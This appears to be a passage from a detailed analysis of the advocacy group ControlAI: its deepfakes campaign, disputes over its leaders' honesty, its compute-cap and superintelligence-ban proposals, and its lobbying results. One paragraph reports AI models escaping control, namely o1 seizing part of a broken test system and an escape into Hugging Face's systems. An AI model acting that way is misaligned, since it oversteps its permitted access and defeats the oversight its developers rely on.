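| Person sharing it | Criminal and civil liability | A crime, with up to two years in prison |
| Social media company | Existing duties, plus new ones on AI companies | Fines of up to 10 per cent of global turnover; 48-hour removal proposed |
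| Maker of a nudify app | Liability unless it took reasonable steps | New offence in the Crime and Policing Bill |
| Developer of a general image model | Liability unless it took reasonable steps | No equivalent duty in these laws |
| Compute provider | Liability unless it took reasonable steps | No equivalent duty in these laws |

Parliament therefore adopted only part of ControlAI's approach. In the New Jersey example, British law would now apply to the boy and, under the bill, to the app maker, but to nobody further up the supply chain.

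According to Resemble AI, the offence of supplying nudification tools covers only tools "primarily designed" for that purpose. Miotti and Wasil had warned about a similar limit in an earlier British bill, which would have required prosecutors to prove that a toolmaker intended people to make intimate images. They predicted that companies would claim to be helping people edit pictures with consent. Companies may be able to make the same claim under this offence, though a jury will find it hard to believe if their app advertises undressing women.

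ControlAI's influence on these laws is hard to detect. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had recommended new offences on intimate images in 2022, before ControlAI existed. Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer, signed ControlAI's statement and then introduced her own bill on sexual deepfakes in September 2024, aimed at people who make or request the images. Targeting them was the part of ControlAI's programme with the most support from elsewhere. The duties it proposed for developers and compute providers, which were more distinctively its own, are not in the law.

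### The dispute over the leaders' honesty

The campaign drew criticism again two years later, in a comment on a LessWrong post of 21 February, *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026). Alfour accused AI policy groups of avoiding the subject of extinction and cited ControlAI's more direct approach as proof that they didn't need to avoid it. The commenter said he was glad ControlAI had stopped working on deepfakes, because campaigns on current issues often lead to dishonest scaremongering.

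Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further and called the campaign misleading. He thought it greatly exaggerated the problem of deepfakes, relied on "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and made no real arguments. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith. He wrote that he would be surprised if its leaders really thought deepfakes were so terrible, and he suspected they mostly wanted to slow AI down. He thought that if AI posed no risk of extinction, substantial regulation of AI to prevent deepfakes would obviously not be worth it.

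Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He pointed out that the page Habryka had criticised was written for the general public and that the arguments were in the policy report. He then spelled out the page's slogans: deepfakes make scams and identity theft easier, people use them to make pornography of others without consent, and they are so easy to make that anyone could become a victim. He asked Habryka which passages exaggerated the danger and invited him to make his case about costs, which he said Habryka had never sent him. Alfour was rude, and another commenter told him his critics were his allies. He did not directly answer the accusation about motives.

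Habryka was wrong that the campaign made no arguments. Miotti and Wasil's paper contains worked cases, comparisons with other industries and replies to objections, though the replies are incomplete. His criticism of the statistics was better founded, because ControlAI's description of what Onfido had measured was too broad. His view of the drawbacks is plausible for the full supply-chain proposal, which could have ended the free release of image models and required a lot of monitoring. It is much less plausible for a ban on nudify apps, which have few legitimate uses.

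While the campaign was under way, Leahy had told TIME that deepfakes were a popular first step towards regulating AGI, which is close to Habryka's guess about the campaign's motives. Leahy does not seem to have been hiding this goal, since he shared it with a well-known magazine. The concern about deepfakes could still be sincere, because someone can want to protect schoolgirls from fake pornography and also hope that the resulting law will be useful later.

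But lawmakers may not have read TIME. The statement they signed does not mention extinction or AGI, and neither does the January policy summary. In Miotti and Wasil's paper, the word "extinction" appears only in the reference list, in the title of one of their earlier papers. ControlAI's staff may have explained the connection in meetings, but an MP who relied on the written material would have thought the group cared about deepfakes for their own sake.

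Alfour's own standard makes this awkward for ControlAI. In the same discussion he wrote that many people think it dishonest to work on AI policy, believe in extinction risk and not make that belief "abundantly clear". In October 2023 he and Leahy had publicly accused other safety researchers of much the same failing. Two months later ControlAI began a campaign whose main documents left extinction out. To his credit, Alfour used the deepfakes campaign in his post as an example of what ControlAI should not do again, and said its leaders knew the temptation "from the inside". He also said the early campaigns had helped get funding started.

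A broader accusation appeared in another LessWrong comment, which Miotti quoted in his 2026 reply. The commenter called ControlAI's leadership "quite consistently deceptive" and accused it of "strategic conflation" of existential risk, presumably with other AI dangers. Miotti asked for specific examples with sources and complained that Habryka had been making vague accusations for years. He noted that the group's homepage mentions extinction and that more than 130 lawmakers had backed a campaign that does so explicitly.

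He also listed occasions when he, Leahy or Alfour had spoken publicly about extinction, including Leahy's address at the House of Lords in September 2023, a Cambridge Union debate that October, and testimony to Canadian parliamentary committees in 2025 and 2026. The list is enough to rebut the word "consistently", since they have talked about extinction for years, often to politicians. The quoted accusation also contains no example of a false statement.

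However, the dated entries skip from October 2023 to October 2024, which leaves out the whole deepfakes campaign. Miotti could have filled the gap with Leahy's TIME interview. It is better evidence for his side than anything on the list, because in it Leahy, one of the accused, publicly linked deepfakes to extinction during the campaign. The interview does not help his side on the statement that lawmakers signed.

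None of the signatories seems to have complained publicly of being misled. Alex Sobel, one of the 41 MPs, introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence in 2026, which he would probably not have done if he felt the group had tricked him over deepfakes.

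## Writing a policy programme: from a cap on computing power to a ban

ControlAI's first three campaigns all asked for much less than a ban on superintelligence. In the autumn of 2023, Miotti was also writing policy papers that went much further. Together with two long documents from a year later, these papers help to show that the ban was mostly a new public message rather than a new belief. Miotti had drafted a treaty against superintelligence by November 2023, before the deepfakes campaign began. But along the way he dropped the idea that governments should run a laboratory that might eventually build superintelligence.

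### One laboratory for the whole world

Miotti proposed a shared laboratory in a TIME article shortly before the Bletchley summit, when he was Conjecture's head of governance and strategy. *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* called for a "Multilateral AGI Consortium", or MAGIC, which would be the only body in the world legally allowed to develop the most advanced AI. He modelled it on CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries run together, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material. He also compared AGI to lethal pathogens, because governments either ban research on engineering them or confine it to very secure laboratories.

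Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) worked out the details that October in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Under their proposal, nobody outside the consortium could train a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU later imposed its stricter duties. Member governments would order cloud companies, which rent computers to most AI developers, to block larger training runs. They argued that this would need no new domestic monitoring because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. Later, members would keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out.

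MAGIC itself could go past the limit, but slowly. The stated aim was "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship." Its scientists would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to make equally capable ones that were provably safe. If they succeeded, they would gradually make the models more capable; otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, followed by general-purpose systems.

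The paper lists cognitive emulation, Conjecture's own research programme, among the safer designs. It gives Miotti's affiliation but doesn't mention this connection. It concedes that such designs could not compete with conventional models trained on more computing power. A monopoly would therefore have removed their main disadvantage.

### Three tiers and a kill switch

*Taking control*, the policy paper for the Bletchley summit, combined MAGIC with rules for everyone else. Small models would be exempt from MAGIC's rules, models above a "danger threshold" would need a regulator's approval, and only MAGIC could train models above the 10^24 limit, which the paper describes as "around the size of ChatGPT".

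To get approval, a company would have to prove its model safe before building it, for instance by showing that the model could not deceive people on its own initiative. This reversed the burden of proof in scaling policies, which let development continue until tests find a danger. But the paper says that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Until someone found a method, a strict regulator would therefore have had to refuse almost everyone, making the middle tier a second ban in practice.

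Governments would also build a "kill switch", meaning the staff, legal powers and contacts needed to stop a training run or withdraw a model in an emergency. They would hold drills, perhaps by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

The timetable was ambitious. One leading country would impose the cap on its own companies and draft a treaty, a second summit would consider the treaty six months after Bletchley, and most major AI powers would sign it within a year. The second summit, in Seoul, took place on schedule but produced voluntary promises instead of a treaty. ControlAI kept the same order in the Direct Institutional Plan, with national laws first and a treaty afterwards.

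### The treaty of November 2023

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, turned these ideas into legal articles. States would prohibit AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations and regulate those trained with more than 10^21. By the usual estimate, a model with a billion parameters would pass the lower threshold after training on about 170 billion word fragments. A separate clause would prohibit human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence, however little computing power they need.

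This was stricter than anything ControlAI was asking for in public. The treaty forbids possessing or using a system above the limit as well as developing one. Corporate Europe Observatory later thought that GPT-4 had taken more than ten times the computing power the limit allowed. If so, the treaty would have made an existing commercial product illegal. The clause on AGI might also have covered GPT-4. The treaty defines AGI as human-level performance on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and *Taking control* had pointed out that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam.

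The enforcement is much weaker than the prohibitions. Governments would report where they had large concentrations of chips, but they would only promise to negotiate over inspections and an international agency. They would report suspected violators to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the two most likely violators, can each veto a response. Governments would meet in Geneva once a year to review the limit. The agency could lift the limit after finding "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

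The current versions of *Taking control* and the treaty name only Miotti as author. The original version of *Taking control* also lists Akash Wasil, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, credits him with both the paper and the treaty.

### The case for extinction risk in *The Compendium*

In October 2024 the group published its argument and its plan separately. The argument was *The Compendium*, in which Leahy, Alfour and colleagues set out their whole view of the race to AGI.

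Much of *The Compendium* makes the general case for extinction risk, but its emphasis on motive sets it apart. It describes the companies as "ideologically motivated", backed by Big Tech, with governments being drawn in. Conjecture's executives had said much the same about motive in June 2023. The prologue is openly hostile to the companies. Leahy and colleagues told one reader that the hostility was deliberate and that they were waiting to see whether it put people off.

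ControlAI's *The Race to AGI*, a short version of the case, adds that progress is "bottlenecked only by resources" such as chips and electricity. If that were true, a cap on computing power would be nearly enough. But in an interview that autumn, Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti said that better methods had produced massive improvements with no extra computing power, and that policy had to go beyond compute limits.

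### The plan in *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path*, which Miotti also published in October 2024, has three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries immediately pass laws that should stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, "Stability", they set up international institutions so that rivalry does not destroy the arrangement. Phase 2, "Flourishing", is for working out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

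The plan assumes that superintelligence could otherwise arrive in 3 to 15 years. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that he chose 20 years partly because governments are slow and partly as a "forcing function". The number let him ask whether each measure would hold that long, rather than whether it would help a little. The measures must be strong enough to hold for at least 20 years, and the ban does not expire after that.

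Phase 0 prohibits superintelligence. Nobody can yet say at what point a system becomes superintelligent, so Phase 0 also restricts several things that could lead to superintelligence.

**AI that improves AI.** A limit on AI is of little use if AI can quickly design its way past it, so the programme would bar any "found system" from playing "a major role" in improving another. Miotti uses the term for AI, such as ChatGPT, that developers arrive at through mathematical optimisation instead of writing it by hand. Under this rule, GPT-4 would not have been allowed to help considerably with GPT-5, but it could have transcribed a meeting about it. Courts would settle the cases in between. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) objects that "major" is hopelessly vague when programmers routinely let AI write a first draft of their code. A narrow reading would achieve nothing, and developers would fight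 a broad one.

The rule would be far more disruptive now than in 2024. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which refers to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) questions how likely the danger is, arguing that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear a more capable successor, just as people do. His argument offers some reassurance about AI acting on its own, but it doesn't apply to engineers telling an AI to help build the next model.

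Miotti's example of AI that escapes containment was o1, an OpenAI model. During a test in 2024, it found that a hacking puzzle was broken, gained control of part of the system running the test, and solved the puzzle in a new copy. It never left the server. The escape into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was much more serious. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes it as the most prominent of several recent incidents. Under the plan, a developer would have to remove or constrain the ability to escape, or give up the model. A model that is good at testing a company's defences is probably also good at escaping, so the rule might prohibit any AI with strong hacking skills.

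**Unbounded AI.** Miotti wanted AI developers to be able to say in advance what a model can't do, just as engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear before they build it. This is fairly easy for a program that only reads cancer scans, but the developer of a general model would have to show, for example, that it could not help anyone make a biological weapon. Miotti thought this was possible in principle but said that nobody had done it, so developers of the most useful models would have the most trouble complying.

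**AI with too much general ability.** Developers of powerful models would need a licence. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of the plan, notes that national regulators could shut down training runs or entire projects. The plan limits the computing power for each model. It also limits the total in each data centre, so that anyone breaking the rules would need a long time to finish an illegal model.

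The second limit makes an illegal training run slower. If a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations to train and the law allows a data centre 10^19 operations a second, the run would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, which gives inspectors plenty of time to notice it. If researchers then found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, the run would take about four months.

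### Comparing the plans

| | Hausenloy and colleagues and *Taking control*, October 2023 | Miotti's treaty, November 2023 | *A Narrow Path*, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law would ban | Training above 10^24 FLOP outside MAGIC | All systems above 10^24 FLOP; AGI and superintelligence at any size | Superintelligence, plus AI that improves AI, can escape or has no known bounds |
| How governments would detect it | Cloud companies' records and chip tracking | Self-reported chip locations; inspections still to be negotiated | Inspections, data centre limits and tests of ability; later, monitoring built into chips |
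| Who would enforce it | Member governments and MAGIC | Governments, then an international agency | National regulators and a commission like the IAEA |
| When it could end | When MAGIC could show that more powerful AI was safe | When the agency had compelling evidence of safety | No end date; designed to hold for at least 20 years |

*A Narrow Path* still proposes a shared laboratory, which Miotti called GUARD in the Future of Life Institute interview. GUARD could do more advanced research than private companies and would share the results with member countries once it had proved them safe. But unlike MAGIC, its purpose is limited to "transformative AI, not super intelligence", and Miotti presented it as a way to keep countries from developing superintelligence by themselves.

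In other respects the programme became milder. In 2023 Miotti wanted to outlaw AGI and everything above the level of ChatGPT, but in 2024 he stressed that ControlAI opposed only superintelligence. It is therefore hard to argue that the group's leaders became more alarmed between the early campaigns and the later demand for a ban.

The change in proposals for what should follow a ban does look like a change of mind, or at least a loss of confidence. Hausenloy and colleagues had cited the treaty that saved the ozone layer as a precedent for stewardship. Miotti's *The AI Ban We Need* (2025) used the same precedent to argue for prohibition. In 2026 he wrote that it was "unclear to us" whether the work after a ban would ever include developing superintelligence safely. He was sure only that any attempt would need a globally enforced ban first.

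### Computing power as a measure of danger

A cap on training compute rests on the assumption that dangerous models take a lot of computing power to train. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that such rules can quickly go out of date, because a system's abilities depend increasingly on the software around the model and on the computing power it uses while running. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 already gave better answers by "thinking" for longer.

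Hausenloy and colleagues saw part of this problem and proposed lowering the cap as methods improved. That would work for a few years. But if better methods halved the computing power needed every year, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 to about 10^21, the treaty's lower threshold, after ten years and to about 10^18 after twenty. A single high-end chip can perform 10^18 operations in under an hour. Actual gains may run out long before then, but a cap that has to last 20 years could end up restricting ordinary computers.

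The best argument for the extra prohibitions in *A Narrow Path* is that methods like o1's challenge compute limits. Miotti conceded this to the Future of Life Institute but denied that such methods defeated his plan. He proposed testing AI systems against people who work remotely. Any system that outperformed them would face the same rules as one that had crossed a compute threshold, however little computing power it had used. ControlAI kept limits on both computing power and capability in its 2025 policy brief for governments.

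Under this test, a model can be compared with remote workers only after someone has built it, and Hausenloy and colleagues, including Miotti, had earlier rejected checks on finished models as too late. A compute cap can stop a model from being built but may miss an efficient one, which a test of ability would catch, though perhaps after it had become dangerous. Using both is better than relying on either, although neither would reliably stop a small, secretive group with a much better method.

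### Rivals who cheat

Countries might sign a ban and break it, or refuse to sign and pull ahead. Miotti answered that the world had restricted dangerous technologies before, with nuclear weapons, biological weapons and human cloning, and that the alternative to cooperation was war. These efforts have a mixed record. The IAEA's inspectors did not stop North Korea from building a bomb, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the convention against them. The world survived those failures, but if Miotti is right about superintelligence, it might not survive a single successful violation, so a ban would have to work better than its precedents did.

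*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* looks at how the plan might fail in China. It questions the assumption that national regulators would have "adequate independence from political decision-making", because officials who answer to the government may not stop a project the government wants. To address this, the plan would have to rely on foreign inspection, which it provides for by having countries monitor one another as well as themselves.

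Newer work on verification gives some reason for optimism. Rodriguez and Cox summarise *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues in which the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway self-improvement. According to *Introducing Plan A*, auditors would work in each other's data centres and in the chip factories, so that each side could be sure of seeing at least 98.5 per cent of the other's chips. This is more plausible than monitoring software, because chips are physical goods from a handful of factories. But a country with ten million advanced chips could still hide up to 150,000, and each improvement in training methods would make those more useful.

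Kokotajlo's group also disagrees with ControlAI about the goal. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious work on alignment. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". A government might find it easier to sign an agreement that ends in superintelligence than an open-ended ban. But it would also have a motive to prepare for the agreement's end, and an open-ended ban is meant to remove that motive.

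Enforcing a ban can be dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists war between great powers among the catastrophes that any strategy should avoid, alongside misuse and loss of control. Miotti preferred sanctions and export controls, and acknowledged that forcing a nuclear power to do anything is "quite tricky". If a nuclear power defied the ban and sanctions failed, the plan would leave few options short of such a war.

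### Power in the hands of the enforcers

The policy analyst Dean Ball raised a different objection to a ban, according to the Marketing AI Institute. He argued that governments could enforce a ban only by creating an official institution to develop superintelligence. Governments already have armies and police, and Ball thought that giving them sole control of this technology would be "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

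This is a strong objection to MAGIC, which was such an institution. Hausenloy and colleagues promised to share its benefits among all members, but they didn't set out voting rules or explain what would stop the most powerful members from taking it over. The objection is weaker against *A Narrow Path*, because a government can outlaw something without building it, as many have done with biological weapons. But GUARD would still have the most capable AI in the world, and whoever controlled it would have a large advantage.

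Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, wants the opposite policy. He would open up self-improvement to as many people as possible, because restrictions let whoever has the best model pull further ahead. He was complaining about a company that limited what its customers could do. A law binding every developer would be fairer, but it would not satisfy him, because he opposes any slowing of self-improvement.

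In response to worries about authoritarian control, Miotti said that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard and few people feel oppressed by that. He also argued that restricting a few large data centres now would require much less surveillance than controlling dangerous AI after it had spread to millions of homes. This second argument is convincing as long as dangerous models need large data centres. If they no longer do, his plan would require the intrusive monitoring he hoped to avoid.

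### What people would give up

All of these plans assume that most of the benefits of AI come from systems they would not restrict. *Taking control* gives cancer detection as an example. The assumption was badly wrong for the 2023 cap, which would have ruled out GPT-4 and the stronger general-purpose models that followed it, along with everything people now use them for.

*A Narrow Path* would give up less, and Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that AI would automate "the vast majority" of labour even without superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with his test against remote workers, because an AI that could take over most jobs would surely outperform them and so come under the restrictions. Regulators could allow many systems that each do one job well, but companies would lose the convenience of a single model that can do all of them.

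Kokotajlo's group thinks the economy could keep growing during a slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group's scenario still has economic growth "roughly doubling every year". A ban with no end date would give up more, including any cures or other discoveries that only a superintelligence could make. Miotti acknowledges a trade-off between speed and safety. In 2026 he also acknowledged that a coalition strong enough to ban superintelligence might go on to ban other technologies, which he called a bad outcome, "although a better one than extinction".

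## Narrowing to one demand and measuring the response

By October 2024 ControlAI's leaders had published *A Narrow Path*, their programme for banning superintelligence, but none of their public campaigns had asked politicians to support a ban. In November they began briefing British lawmakers individually on extinction risk and asking each to sign a statement. In March 2025 they made this their whole strategy and called it the Direct Institutional Plan.

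### Why the short campaigns stopped

In his February 2026 LessWrong post, Alfour wrote that ControlAI ran its early campaigns on Bletchley, the AI Act and deepfakes "to get things going funding-wise", and afterwards raised enough money for a long campaign on superintelligence. That makes sense for a new group, because donors want to see results, and a summit or a half-finished law gives a small team something to show within weeks. Alfour doesn't say who gave the money or how much.

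After the deepfakes campaign and before adopting the new plan, the leaders tried what Alfour calls "traditional methods", which he doesn't describe. They could not tell how much they had contributed to events. The earlier campaigns had the same problem, since the public record only weakly supports ControlAI's claims about Bletchley and the AI Act. Lawmakers' signatures are easier to attribute, because the list shows who signed and ControlAI knows whether its staff met them first.

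Working on one subject also lets a campaign build on its earlier results. An MP who has signed a statement on superintelligence may later speak in a debate about it or propose an amendment, whereas a journalist who covered Bletchley was little help with a Brussels negotiation a month later. But a group with one demand loses allies who joined for other reasons, such as the actors' union and the women's groups that joined over deepfakes.

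### The advice that ControlAI rejected

According to Alfour, many policy experts warned ControlAI that extinction, superintelligence and even binding regulation were too far outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme. Some recommended focusing on "current issues" instead. He doesn't name the experts, so readers can't check what they said or when.

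The advice had some merit, because a politician who takes one campaigner for a crank may refuse to meet the next. Conjecture's anonymous critics had already warned in 2023 that its outreach was using up goodwill. Alfour replies that the experts had misjudged what was holding politicians back. He divides the work into four steps: getting a lawmaker's attention, informing them, persuading them to care, and finding something they can do. Most lawmakers ControlAI met had never heard of superintelligence or the warnings about it. He says that once they had, they needed little persuading, because people naturally care about staying alive.

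ControlAI's experience shows he was right that politicians would listen. By February 2026 its staff had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had signed. But the subject was less taboo than his account implies. Rishi Sunak had quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in a speech as prime minister in October 2023, more than a year before the briefings began.

Alfour's claim that persuasion is "literally the easiest step" is less convincing. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), reported that about half of briefed UK lawmakers go on to support the campaign. Some of the others may have agreed but had other reasons not to sign, since ministers can't join campaigns against their own government's policy and some MPs avoid public statements. Even so, with about half not signing, persuasion is not obviously the easiest step.

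### The Direct Institutional Plan

The plan's first step is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that could lead to it. The second is to inform lawmakers, ministers, civil servants, journalists and everyone else who matters in the democratic process, and convince them to take a position on those policies.

ControlAI had largely finished the first step when it published the plan. Besides banning the deliberate development of superintelligence, it wanted to prohibit AI capable of hacking or of automating AI research, and to make companies show, before running an AI, that it would not use a forbidden ability. It had also tried the second step on UK lawmakers. In less than three months, more than 20 of them signed, over a third of those it had briefed.

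Anyone can carry out the plan without ControlAI's permission. ControlAI's *How to Help* encourages outside groups to take its policy brief to public officials, and offers phone advice to groups that have contacted more than five. Individuals can use an automated form to email their MP.

*Designing the DIP* explains why ControlAI's leaders preferred this plan to other approaches to the same danger. They wanted a plan that dealt with the whole problem, that they could state openly, that would improve with more money and people, and that worked through democratic institutions. They thought testing organisations such as METR failed the first requirement, because a tester can find and report a danger but nothing then stops the company from carrying on. They also accused Open Philanthropy, the main donor in effective altruism, of trying to place trusted people in AI companies and governments instead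 of telling the public about the risk.

The complaint about testing is fair, but ControlAI needs the testers, because its proposal that companies show what an AI will not do depends on someone having a reliable way to check. The last step of its plan also depends on others. ControlAI can inform lawmakers and collect their signatures, but normally only a government with a majority can pass a law, and nothing obliges that government to listen to the signatories.

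The claim that the plan can grow with more staff has better support. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Each extra pair of advisers could presumably do something similar until they ran out of lawmakers willing to meet them.

### What a supporter has signed

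The UK campaign statement on ControlAI's website is four sentences long. It first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction to be a global priority, which a signatory can accept as true whatever they think of the risk. It then praises specialised AI, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the UK to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

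A supporter has therefore endorsed a warning about security and a request for regulation, but not a prohibition or any estimate of how likely extinction is. The promise in the last sentence comes from the Labour Party's election manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to keep it.

ControlAI's other texts ask for more:

| Text | What ControlAI asks for |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes statement, 2023–2024 | "Deepfakes must be banned" |
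| UK superintelligence statement, from late 2024 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| Direct Institutional Plan, March 2025 | A ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, and licences for advanced AI |
| Canadian and German statements | An international prohibition |
| Home page, August 2026 | A prohibition |

Lawmakers who signed on deepfakes thus supported a ban, while those who signed on superintelligence supported only regulation, even though ControlAI considers superintelligence far more dangerous. The milder wording probably attracted more signatures, but it also makes them easy to misread. In August 2026, ControlAI's home page reported the support of more than 125 UK lawmakers under a headline about prohibiting superintelligence, so a visitor could reasonably have concluded that all of them wanted a ban. The statement for German lawmakers does call for a ban, but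 it says that "Canada should negotiate" the agreement, evidently because ControlAI adapted it hurriedly from the Canadian version.

Supporters want different things when they speak for themselves. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a short Lords debate on 8 January and thanked ControlAI for help with his speech (Hansard, 2026). Nine of the twelve members who spoke, not counting the minister, are on ControlAI's list. Fairfax asked the government to prevent superintelligence in Britain and seek to prohibit it worldwide, and Lord Goldsmith wanted a ban until people know how to control it. Baroness Cass agreed with nearly everything Fairfax had said. But Baroness Kidron mostly discussed Britain's dependence on American technology firms, and Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, wanted an agreed definition of AGI and better international coordination.

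Even Baroness Berger, who heads the Lords campaign, has described its goal without mentioning a ban. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean serious investment in British AI and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place".

A September 2026 letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, is better evidence of support for a ban. According to Stan, more than 70 MPs and peers asked him to back Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. ControlAI had 93 supporters in the two Houses in May, so the group willing to ask for a ban was not much smaller than the group that had asked for regulation. The two groups do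 not overlap entirely. Baroness Benjamin, for example, signed the letter but is not among the roughly 120 names on ControlAI's published list. Some supporters had also individually gone further than the statement. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, argued in his RUSI commentary that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban.

### How fast the list grew

ControlAI had just over 20 supporters in the spring of 2025. It passed 100 in the second week of December (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*) and reached 125 by 5 May 2026. It therefore gained about eight supporters a month in its first year and about five a month over the next five months. In August the home page still listed "over 125", although Miotti has elsewhere put the number above 130.

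The slowdown does not fit Alfour's prediction in February that things would "only snowball from here". The most willing lawmakers may have signed first. ControlAI's advisers may also have spent more time on debates and legislation, which would be sensible but would add few names.

The deepfakes campaign is a rough comparison. It won the support of the 63 legislators named on ControlAI's site in about seven months, or 9 a month, while the superintelligence campaign gained 125 in 16 months, or about 8 a month. So the subject that experts considered too extreme attracted support almost as quickly as one on which nearly everyone agreed. If politicians had been unwilling to mention extinction, the gap should have been much wider.

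The two rates are not fully comparable, however. The deepfakes list was mostly MPs, 41 in all, or about six a month. The superintelligence list had roughly 46 MPs in May 2026, or about three a month, and a larger share of peers and members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. More than half of the MPs who signed on deepfakes were Labour members in opposition, who could criticise the government freely, but since July 2024 criticising the government has meant criticising their own side.

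The campaigns also differed in effort. ControlAI has not said how many staff worked on deepfakes, and its partners in that campaign had their own members and publicity. The length of the later campaign is uncertain too, because ControlAI dates its systematic briefings from November 2024, while the 16 months run from December. Counting from November would lower the rate to about seven a month.

### The EA Forum evaluation

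The most detailed assessment of the campaign appeared on the EA Forum in 2026. Its two authors, one of whom uses the name lgonza, belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. ControlAI supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism, but their evaluation is not independent.

They compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns, chosen for variety in size, method and subject. They found that about three full-time advisers had gained 125 supporters in 16 months, which they considered among the fastest and most efficient results in the group.

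| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 MPs and peers, 32 devolved members | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs, 54 peers | 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 80, down from over 130 | 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate policies | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informally |
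| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown |
| Results UK, on international development | Over 375 in parliamentary groups | 40 years | 6–8 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 |

Some of these are poor comparisons. Greenpeace was recruiting voters rather than lawmakers, and joining a parliamentary group on development is a much smaller commitment than backing a policy. The most useful comparisons are Zero Hour, the People's Pledge and the Big Ask, which all asked MPs to support a particular demand.

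ControlAI looks less exceptional if only MPs are counted. It gained about 35 MPs a year, compared with 35 for Zero Hour, 87 for the People's Pledge and 118 for the Big Ask. The evaluation's figure of 94 a year for ControlAI is correct but includes peers and devolved members, whom the People's Pledge didn't count. MPs matter more in this comparison because the Commons decides whether a government survives and can usually override the Lords.

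The two campaigns were also closer in efficiency than the claim suggests. ControlAI gained about 31 lawmakers a year per adviser, while Zero Hour gained about 22 per staff member if it had two staff, or 45 if it had one. But Zero Hour also had more than 75,000 registered supporters putting pressure on MPs, so a campaign without such a base might find ControlAI's method easier to copy.

lgonza's strongest argument for ControlAI is that its subject was new. Zero Hour began after Parliament had passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency, whereas lgonza could find only one serving legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign. But an unfamiliar subject does not make a demanding request. The evaluation rates the statement as a high commitment, and that seems too generous for a call on the government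 to fulfil its manifesto.

ControlAI's results in Canada suggest how lawmakers respond when it asks for more. One staff member had met about 100 Canadian lawmakers by the spring of 2026, and by August more than 30 had signed a statement calling for prohibition. That is at most about a third, compared with half of those briefed in Britain. The countries differ in other ways, but a tougher statement seems to attract fewer supporters, though still a respectable number.

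The evaluation's conversion rate of 48.5 per cent leaves out politicians who signed without a meeting or before one began. Applied to about 160 meetings, that rate gives roughly 78 supporters, which would leave more than 40 who signed some other way, perhaps after an email or a word from a colleague. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to the more than 10,000 emails that ControlAI's British subscribers sent.

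ControlAI had much less success with ministers, whom the plan also covers. Official records from late 2024 to late 2025 show at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The department responsible for AI had 314 such meetings with the industry or its supporters and none with ControlAI. lgonza reasonably presents this as evidence of how much opposition ControlAI faced, but it also shows that the campaign had mostly reached people who do not make government policy.

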